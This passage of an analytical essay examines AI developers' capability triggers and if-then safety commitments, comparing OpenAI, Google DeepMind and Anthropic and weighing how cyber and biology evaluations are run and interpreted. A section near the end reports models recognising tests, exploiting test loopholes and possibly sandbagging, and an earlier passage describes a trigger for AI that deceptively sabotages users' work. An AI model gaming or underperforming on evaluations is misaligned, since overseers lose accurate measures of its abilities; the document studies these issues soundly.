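Most developers avoid relying on such uncertain estimates by tying safeguards to what a model can do. They then have to describe the capability precisely enough that two people with the same test results would agree on whether the model has it, and few published triggers do this.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. Anterola and colleagues quote its "High" trigger for this area. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The trigger specifies a capability (help in creating known threats), an actor (novices) and a baseline (the tools of 2021). A complete if-then commitment also needs an indicator that shows when a model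 has the capability, a safety margin, safeguards, and a rule for what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

The actor matters because a model that explains standard laboratory methods could help a novice a lot but a virologist hardly at all. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's equivalent covers "low to medium resourced actors", which describes their resources but not their skill.

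Whether a model meets a capability trigger can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of success with the tools of 2021, 3 percent with a competitor's current model and 3.3 percent with a new model. The new model more than triples the chance compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by only a tenth compared with the competitor's model, an increase its developer could call insignificant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that several members use a moving baseline. Microsoft compares a model with the tools available now, while Meta considers whether it allows "net new" outcomes that other frontier models don't.

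The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual rise in total risk under moving baselines "risk creep", but it also sees problems with a fixed baseline. A developer that keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI mixes the two approaches. Its biological trigger has a fixed baseline, but the company may relax the required safeguards if a competitor has released a similar system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

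The indicator is the part companies most often leave out. Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In practice, the company decides when it writes the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. By contrast, Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber trigger that is almost entirely an indicator. A model would reach it by completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least once, using no more than 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Two testers could easily agree on the result, though they might disagree about whether the simulation resembles a real network.

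A developer needs a safety margin because a model can pass a trigger between two rounds of tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a later model scored 76 percent in November. A company that had set its trigger at 70 percent and tested twice a year might have had no warning. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach its High level.

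The standard of proof can also provide a margin. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the level above High. Suppose experts see a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule the capability out would add safeguards, while one that acts only on proof would not. The safeguards will sometimes be a waste of money, but the expense seems reasonable when the alternative is to discover the capability after release.

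Companies describe safeguards differently. According to AI News, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. For its lower biological trigger, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument can change with the threat, whereas attackers may find ways around a list of measures. But a list is easier to check, because someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

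A commitment should also specify how sure the developer must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify this and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because safeguards that stop 90 percent of attackers and safeguards that stop 99.9 percent could both count as sufficient, even though the first let through 100 times as many.

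The last part is what the developer will do if it can't provide the safeguards. The clearest answer is to stop. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally. Readers of its policy have to check which list a safeguard is on.

### Three companies' wording

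The table summarises the triggers set by OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Anthropic (July 2026). OpenAI's triggers may soon change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
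|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lower level | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Cyber, upper level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | None | None |
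| Biology, lower level | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic |
| Biology, upper level | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle alone | None | Replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 |

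The three companies agree most closely on the lower biological level, where all describe help for people who are not leading experts. Anterola and colleagues caution that the companies agree only in wording, since each still decides for itself what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help. They also point out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.5 set off a cyber trigger, because Anthropic had none.

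Anthropic's upper biological trigger shows how a vague phrase can cause trouble. An earlier version covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic admitted many existing models already met a literal reading of this description. Anthropic still judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, because that reading did not match the risk it was worried about.

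By July, Anthropic had rewritten the trigger. A model now reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, all the way from designing a weapon to releasing it. In the examples given in footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, hundreds of such specialists exist, and the team would otherwise use the best AI models of 2023. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which is less than before. But the model has to replace an expert instead of just helping, so the new trigger is probably harder to reach. It is also much easier to debate productively, because a critic can dispute a specific claim about what the team could do.

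### Describing a capability or describing harm

OpenAI defines its triggers by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its triggers by the expected harm that the model adds, which also depends on how many people misuse it and how much damage they do.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of creating a known biological threat from 1 percent to 4 percent. The model probably meets OpenAI's description, whoever the novices are. If five novices a year make an attempt, the model adds 0.15 successes a year. If each success would kill ten people, the added harm is 1.5 expected deaths a year, which few people would call severe. If each would kill 10,000, the added harm is 1,500 expected deaths a year. Google DeepMind's trigger might apply to the same model only in the second case.

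Under a harm-based trigger, a developer can therefore avoid having to install safeguards against a danger that hardly exists. The trigger can also stop applying when the developer restricts access, and start applying years later because criminals have found a use for an old model. This makes it accurate but hard to check, since even an outsider with full access to the model would need to estimate the number of attackers. Phrases such as "meaningful assistance" make OpenAI's wording uncertain in some of the same ways, although they leave fewer quantities to estimate.

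Some triggers also depend on how people use a system. One of Anthropic's triggers covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their users' work in ways that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. To meet it, a system must have some capacity to act independently and deceptively, and people must rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, without training a new one.

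### Deriving a trigger from a limit on harm

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability triggers from a limit on harm, so that the triggers are precise but still tied to the harm they are meant to prevent. A company or regulator first sets the limit, then builds a risk model that connects capabilities to that harm. It uses the model to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit. Those capabilities become the triggers, and the measures that would bring the risk back under the limit become the required safeguards. Evidence from small incidents and near misses can help with the modeling, as can varying the inputs to see which ones matter. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to decide whether plants need new equipment.

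For example, suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a large biological attack. Suppose also that ten groups attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the existing yearly chance is about 1 in 1,000. AI may add the same amount again, so each group's chance may rise to 2 in 10,000. The capability trigger is therefore the ability to double a group's chance of success. Analysts would look for a test result that normally accompanies a doubling and set the indicator somewhat below it.

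Suppose a developer then adds safeguards that keep nine of the ten groups from using the model. The remaining group's chance could rise to 11 in 10,000 before the added risk reached the limit. The regulator could set a second trigger at that elevenfold increase and require stronger safeguards from that point on.

The result depends on numbers nobody has. If 100 groups attempted an attack each year, each with the same chance of success, the limit would allow each group's chance to rise by only 10 percent. A large underestimate of the number of groups would make the trigger far too loose, even if the developer tested its model perfectly.

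Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. Triggers set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. None of the companies SaferAI scored had set the kind of limit the procedure starts from.

Researchers have taken the proposal further than companies have. SaferAI's six-step method supplies the risk model the proposal calls for. Anterola and colleagues then made the first detailed attempt to complete the procedure, covering two kinds of misuse. For cyberattacks, they used estimates of harm to show why it matters whether a model can take over a whole network. Their proposed trigger is one complete attack on the simulated network, and they say this trigger would stand even if those estimates changed. For biology, they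 had too little evidence to do more than sketch a future trigger.

### Whether a limit on harm should decide

A company could write its triggers directly, without first setting a harm limit, but Koessler and colleagues argue that the limit has several benefits. One is consistency. If separate teams write the cyber and biological triggers, one may accept ten times as much risk as the other without anyone noticing. A common limit on expected deaths or losses would reveal the difference, although they admit that risk estimates could do this without a limit. They also argue that a limit keeps attention on harm to society, requires someone to act on the estimates, and means that the acceptable level of risk is decided before a company has a product to sell. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a regulator that prescribes particular measures today may commit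 companies to poor ones.

In their view, the main argument against harm limits is that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in national defences. To discourage conveniently low estimates, a regulator could require companies to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, which should make it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate.

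Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that developers can't foresee or take responsibility for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem, because causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator could apply the limit only to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held responsible. It is also hard to agree on the value of a life or the right amount of caution. But companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so refusing to set a limit doesn't avoid them.

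Koessler and colleagues advise that limits on harm should inform decisions but not determine them. The best reason for this advice is that the estimates of harm are unreliable. For example, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then veto the release. It might also have to run more tests. The estimates would then be a check on triggers that were in the wrong place or had become outdated.

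This advice would let a company keep a trigger that is too loose by its own estimates, either because it has good reason to distrust the estimates or because the capability brings substantial benefits. The first reason is sensible, but the second allows benefits to offset harm, so the harm limit would no longer be non-compensable. A regulator that wants a firm limit could accept only the first reason and require the company to publish its grounds for distrusting the estimates.

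### What experts and companies prefer

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* offers some evidence of what specialists think. Its organisers invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
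| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Models of how harm could occur should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

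Participants liked both kinds of threshold but were less enthusiastic about deriving one from the other. Private-sector participants were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else mildly supported it (0.70). The average response was exactly zero on whether risk estimates should lead to a strict decision rule. Participants also agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given capability (1.13), a serious gap in any if-then commitment.

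The survey can't show that thresholds are a good idea, because it had no question about whether they are. Its questions assumed that somebody would set thresholds, and the organisers acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. The answers also predate most of the triggers now in use.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that triggers are especially useful for dangers that don't exist yet, because they keep developers from paying for safeguards years too early or starting work on them too late. In its account, companies use two thresholds in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", identifies a model that could contribute to extreme harm without further safeguards. The second, an "acceptable deployment threshold", is used to decide whether the model is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place.

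This is a good description of what companies do, but it also shows where they again have to judge how much risk is acceptable. The deployment threshold depends on the model's capabilities, its safeguards and how well society could cope, which are much the same factors as in a risk estimate. Companies word this threshold loosely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

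### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research pose a different problem, because no single chain of events leads from the capability to harm. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress would make every kind of misuse more dangerous, since defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model. Faster progress might also produce systems that people understand less well and can't control. They think no one can build a risk model for this yet because nothing like it has happened before.

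Companies have therefore tied some of their triggers to the speed of progress. OpenAI's trigger describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's trigger refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but doesn't specify a number.

Anthropic's trigger applies if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that still faster progress seems likely to follow. The company must set the normal rate at least as high as the fastest rate it saw over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. If computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so twice the rate would mean an 81-fold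 gain in a year (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because some of the progress comes from extra computation.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a rule that all three companies could accept: progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend produces 15 months of progress, or 12 more than usual. A year at twice the trend also produces 12 extra months. The five-times rule requires this gain in less time, so meeting it takes a more capable model. A company that already accepts a stricter trigger therefore gives up nothing by agreeing to this one.

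To apply the rule, an auditor would follow three steps:

1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.
2. Calculate how many points a year the company's models gained over a fixed past period.
3. Divide the gain between two of its recent leading models by the time between their releases, and check whether the result is at least five times the earlier rate.

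The period in the second step must stay fixed. If the auditor kept updating it, each acceleration would raise the trend, and progress could become many times faster without breaking the trend. The two models in the third step must be at least three months apart. For example, Anterola and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year in 2024 and early 2025. Between November 2025 and April 2026 they gained 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate and well short of five times. If that pace lasted a full year, it would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's own trigger, but that trigger also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automated research was a substantial cause.

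The main weakness of this approach is that it detects faster progress only after it has happened, which leaves no safety margin. A model can't speed up research until it exists, so its effect appears only in the scores of later models. By the time an auditor confirms that progress has been five times faster for three months, the company has already made 15 months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic reduces the problem by counting expected accelerations as well as observed ones. Its trigger also applies if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company could test before progress speeds up.

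A trend can also change for other reasons. A company that buys far more computing power may make faster progress without any help from AI in its research. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, which seems right. It would be more worrying if computing power stopped growing just as AI began to automate research. The two effects could cancel out, leaving overall progress on trend, and the trigger would not be met even as AI took over most of the work.

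Measurement adds further uncertainty. Scores depend on which tests are in the index and how much computation a model may use to answer them, and a company could delay a release to stay under the limit. Small errors matter more for a twofold trigger than for a fivefold one. At a normal rate of 16 points a year, scores rise 4 points in three months, compared with 8 at twice the rate and 20 at five times. An error of 4 points could make a doubling look like normal progress, but a fivefold increase would still be clear. A twofold trigger needs a longer measurement period, which delays the warning even more.

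OpenAI has also proposed general limits on intelligence. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems' behavior. It suggests measuring the levels partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Measuring capability this way would give a warning before anyone knew how a system might cause harm. But OpenAI accepts that such a score can't show whether people can control the system, and it gives little guidance about which safeguards to build.

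### A checklist for a trigger's wording

A reader can ask a question about each part of an if-then commitment. The table applies these questions to Anthropic's rewritten trigger for new biological and chemical weapons.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What must the model be able to do? | Replace a world-leading specialist, from designing a weapon to releasing it |
| Whom does it help? | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
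| Compared with what? | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Which test result would show it? | The trigger names none |
| How much doubt is enough to act? | The trigger doesn't specify |
| Which safeguards must follow? | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, extended to more uses of the model |
| What if the safeguards fall short? | Anthropic won't commit alone to the stricter standard it recommends for the industry |

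The description of the danger is good, and the fixed baseline prevents risk creep. The biggest gap is that the trigger doesn't specify a test, so Anthropic can decide after seeing the results whether they count. Anthropic could fix this by announcing a trial in advance. Teams of recent PhDs might use the model to design and produce something harmless but equally difficult, while other teams attempted the same task with a leading specialist and the AI models of 2023. If the teams with the new model did about as well as the others, the trigger would apply.

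## Testing whether a trigger has been reached

Even when a trigger names a test, people can disagree about what the result means. A model might fail because it lacks the capability, or because the testers gave it too little computation, ran the test too few times or used a version that refuses to hack. The best-documented example is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use in their cyber trigger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the attack, which runs from exploring a simulated company network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it would take a human about 20 hours.

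### Choosing an indicator

Murray and colleagues say a good indicator must be unsaturated (the best models don't already score close to the maximum), validated by outsiders who have repeated the test independently, and relevant to the risk. When Anterola and colleagues applied these conditions to hacking tests, they chose The Last Ones as their main indicator because it covers a long attack instead of a single skill. It doesn't fully meet the validation condition, because AISI has used it on one model after another but no outside group has replicated the results.

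The exact version of a test also matters. CyberGym tests whether models can exploit known flaws in real software. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20 percent on the full set of 1,507 tasks, but 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software. A trigger of "50 percent on CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified which version of the test to use.

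A saturated test can show that a model has passed a trigger, but not how far past it the model is. AISI has a set of short hacking tasks, six of which take experts eight hours or more. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a small budget. This result doesn't show whether it could manage a 40-hour task. AISI expects that its simulated networks will soon also be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, because the networks have no active defenders. A developer therefore needs a harder test ready before its models saturate the current one.

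### Fixing the conditions

Testers have to set a token budget for each run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how this budget affects the scores of up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

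Models do much better on hacking tests when they have larger token budgets. On 71 short exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a network called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two were the oldest, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which already completed most of the steps. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent on this network when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

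Newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their abilities more with each generation. AISI accepts this when it compares models over time, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that its measure of progress stops working. A larger budget is more appropriate for testing a trigger because a well-funded attacker can buy more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. If a model's score is slightly below the trigger and still rising at the largest budget, its developer shouldn't treat the result as a pass.

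Feedback can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test should normally provide this feedback.

A model that refuses to hack can appear unable to hack. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a version that refused less often. But on one test by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. Since attackers may find ways around refusals, it makes sense to test the capability without them and to test the safeguards separately.

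Testers must also record which version of the model they used, because developers often keep improving a model without renaming it. AISI tested two *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the newer one completed the network attack twice as often. Finally, testers should choose the number of runs in advance so that they can't stop as soon as they like the result.

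### Results on the 32-step attack

The table shows how many runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, ended in a complete attack. The last column gives the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range of success rates compatible with the result.

| Model | Source of result | Complete attacks | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | 0 in 10 | 0 to 31% |
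| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card, April 2026 | 1 in 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | 3 in 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 3 in 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | 6 in 10 | 26 to 88% |

The sources disagree about how often GPT-5.5 completed the attack. Anterola and colleagues give 2 in 10 runs and cite the system card, where OpenAI reports 1 in 10. AISI later reported 3 in 10 and did not explain the difference, which could easily be chance. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would succeed at most once in ten runs about 38 percent of the time, and at least three times about 32 percent of the time.

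The two Mythos Preview results could also differ by chance. If both checkpoints had a success rate of 45 percent, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also solved AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is other evidence that it is better. No model had solved that network before.

The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower shows how easy it is to misread a test result. The network is meant to measure attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the office systems that come first, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

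According to OpenAI, AISI judged that GPT-5.5's one complete attack may indicate that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gotten it inside. The simulation has no defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### What ten runs can show

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the attack in all ten runs, but its success rate isn't necessarily zero. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one that succeeds 26 percent of the time would do so about 5 percent of the time. Ten failures therefore show only that the success rate is below about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The table's upper figure is 31 percent because its intervals allow for error in both directions.

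To show that the success rate is below 5 percent, testers need 59 runs with no successes, or 93 runs with at most one. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a run that uses the full budget costs $500, so 59 runs would cost about $30,000, a small expense for a large developer. Time may be a bigger obstacle, as SecureBio had only about a week to test GPT-5.5 before its release.

A 5 percent success rate matters because attackers can target many companies. If they used such a model against 59 equally vulnerable companies, they would have about a 95 percent chance of taking over at least one. In practice, some of the companies would notice the attack and warn others, so the chance would be lower.

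Counting only complete attacks also discards useful information. Opus 4.6 finished 16 of the 32 steps on average, which suggests its true success rate is well below 26 percent. The average for Anthropic's leading models rose from 11 steps in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April. Anyone following those averages could have anticipated a complete attack while the count was still zero. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a model that gets halfway isn't necessarily close to finishing.

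The step counts matter even more for older models. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 failed 15 times, but AISI gave it the full 100 million tokens in only five of its runs. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent, so the claim that no model from before 2026 could complete the attack depends mostly on how early those models got stuck.

More runs on the same network would measure a model's performance more precisely on that network only. The model might succeed because the network happens to contain a flaw the model is good at exploiting. Testers would need many different networks to measure how it performs on company networks in general, and AISI had only two in May 2026.

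### A rule that any success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues based their cyber trigger on the Clopper-Pearson interval because they didn't want it to depend on one lucky run. The trigger applies if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

A single success always puts the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate above zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The lower end is about 0.25 percent for one success in ten attempts and about 0.0025 percent for one in 1,000. Requiring a lower end above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one complete attack, so whether a model meets the requirement depends heavily on how many times the testers try.

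| True success rate | Chance of meeting the trigger in 10 runs | Chance in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that wants to avoid the trigger has an incentive to run the test as few times as possible. Anterola and colleagues would require testers to set the number of runs in advance so that they can't stop early, but the proposal doesn't specify a number.

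One solution is to choose a success rate that matters, such as 5 percent, and apply the trigger when the lower end of the confidence interval is above it. With ten runs, a model would need at least three successes. On the April results, Mythos Preview would have met the trigger, but GPT-5.5 would not have. A developer could still avoid the trigger by running few tests, since a small number of runs rarely provides enough evidence to meet it.

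A better rule would apply the trigger unless the developer shows that the rate is below 5 percent. A developer with ten failures would then have to install the safeguards or do more runs. This rule would need an exception for models that obviously can't complete the attack, such as those that never get past the first few steps.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and counted a network as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but a model with a 5 percent success rate on a network would still have a 44 percent chance of failing all 16 trials. Chance may explain why GPT-5.4 failed one network that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed.

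### From "reached" to "not ruled out"

Developers have begun to apply safeguards against biological risks without proof that a model has reached a trigger. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower biological trigger in May 2025, after tests failed to rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so again in August with GPT-5, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies taking this approach in 2025.

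Most biology tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving it. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't help a novice make one. But if a model answers them all correctly, the danger remains uncertain, because the novice still needs materials and laboratory skills. The tests were therefore enough to clear earlier models, which did badly on them, but they can't establish whether current models, which do well, are dangerous.

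GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a test of how biological sequences affect function. Anthropic called this an early sign of the ability that defines its upper biological trigger, but not sufficient evidence that the model had it. Trials in which people use a model to plan or carry out laboratory work are more informative, but they are slow and usually small.

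By April 2026 Anthropic doubted that anyone could apply its lower trigger with confidence. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anthropic kept treating its models as if they had passed it. This was the safer choice, but it shows that the trigger was no longer much use for distinguishing one model from another.

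OpenAI's High rating also can't show whether a model narrowly missed being cleared or is far more dangerous. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, for both cyber and biological risks. It therefore matters more whether a model has reached Critical.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had not reached the Critical threshold after giving it a large amount of computation and asking it to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model researched for days and found some promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. This is fairly good evidence because the test closely matches the wording of the trigger, though more computation, better tools or more expert guidance might have produced a working attack. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the threshold had been reached when it assessed Astra.

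### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Exploiting a loophole can make a model look more capable than it is. A model can also look less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for signs of test recognition and sandbagging in GPT-5.5. In 22.1 percent of samples, according to results OpenAI published, the model wrote something that suggested it recognised a test of its behaviour. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3 and 11.7 percent. These figures are based only on what the models wrote, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

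In one of Apollo's tests, the model had an incentive to score below 50 percent. It answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly, so it didn't sandbag. But it showed signs of recognising the test in 52 percent of these samples, compared with none when it had no such incentive. This is therefore only weak evidence that it wouldn't sandbag if it thought nobody was checking.

For capability triggers, a model's ability to recognise tests mainly makes failures harder to trust. If a model takes over a simulated network and testers confirm that it didn't use a loophole, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation. A model that fails might lack the ability or might not have tried. Anterola and colleagues give lack of effort and chance as possible explanations for the slight dip in Anthropic's biology trials with Claude Opus 4.6.

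Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model solving hard steps but failing easy ones. They can also repeat a test with different incentives, as Apollo did. Neither method can prove that a model showed its full ability, so if a model often recognises that it is being tested, a developer should require stronger evidence before concluding that it has not reached the trigger.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

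Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anterola and colleagues use the two models to show why companies need a common trigger. Only GPT-5.5 reached a cyber trigger, although by their account it was much less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview.

This comparison overstates the evidence for a large gap between the models. For Mythos Preview, it uses the newer checkpoint's result from May, 6 complete attacks in 10. The figures available in April were 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview and 1 in 10 for GPT-5.5. If both models had a true success rate of 20 percent, two sets of ten runs would differ by two or more successes about 39 percent of the time.

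The two models performed similarly on other tests too. On AISI's short expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 67 percent, with a margin of error of 16 points for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed to the models' similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks.

OpenAI had already given GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 the High rating before GPT-5.5's complete attack, although neither earlier model had completed The Last Ones. On those results, the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would not have applied to either model, so in this case OpenAI took precautions earlier than the proposed common standard would have required.

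The companies also made different decisions about access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the release has the company's strongest safeguards to date. OpenAI updated the card a day after the launch to cover access for software developers. It also invited security professionals to apply for models with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic's effort to secure critical software at more than $100 million. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave partners the newer checkpoint.

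Anthropic therefore appears to have been at least as cautious as OpenAI about access, despite having no cyber trigger. The companies differed mainly in their commitments. OpenAI had published a rule calling for safeguards on a model it rated High, while Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone without violating a cyber threshold of its own.

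## Acting on a trigger and keeping the commitment

Once a model reaches a trigger, or tests fail to rule this out, its developer has to respond. It can limit who uses the model, protect the weights better, hold back the release or stop training. Each response deals with a different danger. Vetting customers won't stop a thief from copying the weights, and cancelling a release doesn't help if the model attacks other companies' computers while its developer is still testing it.

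### Who decides, and how fast

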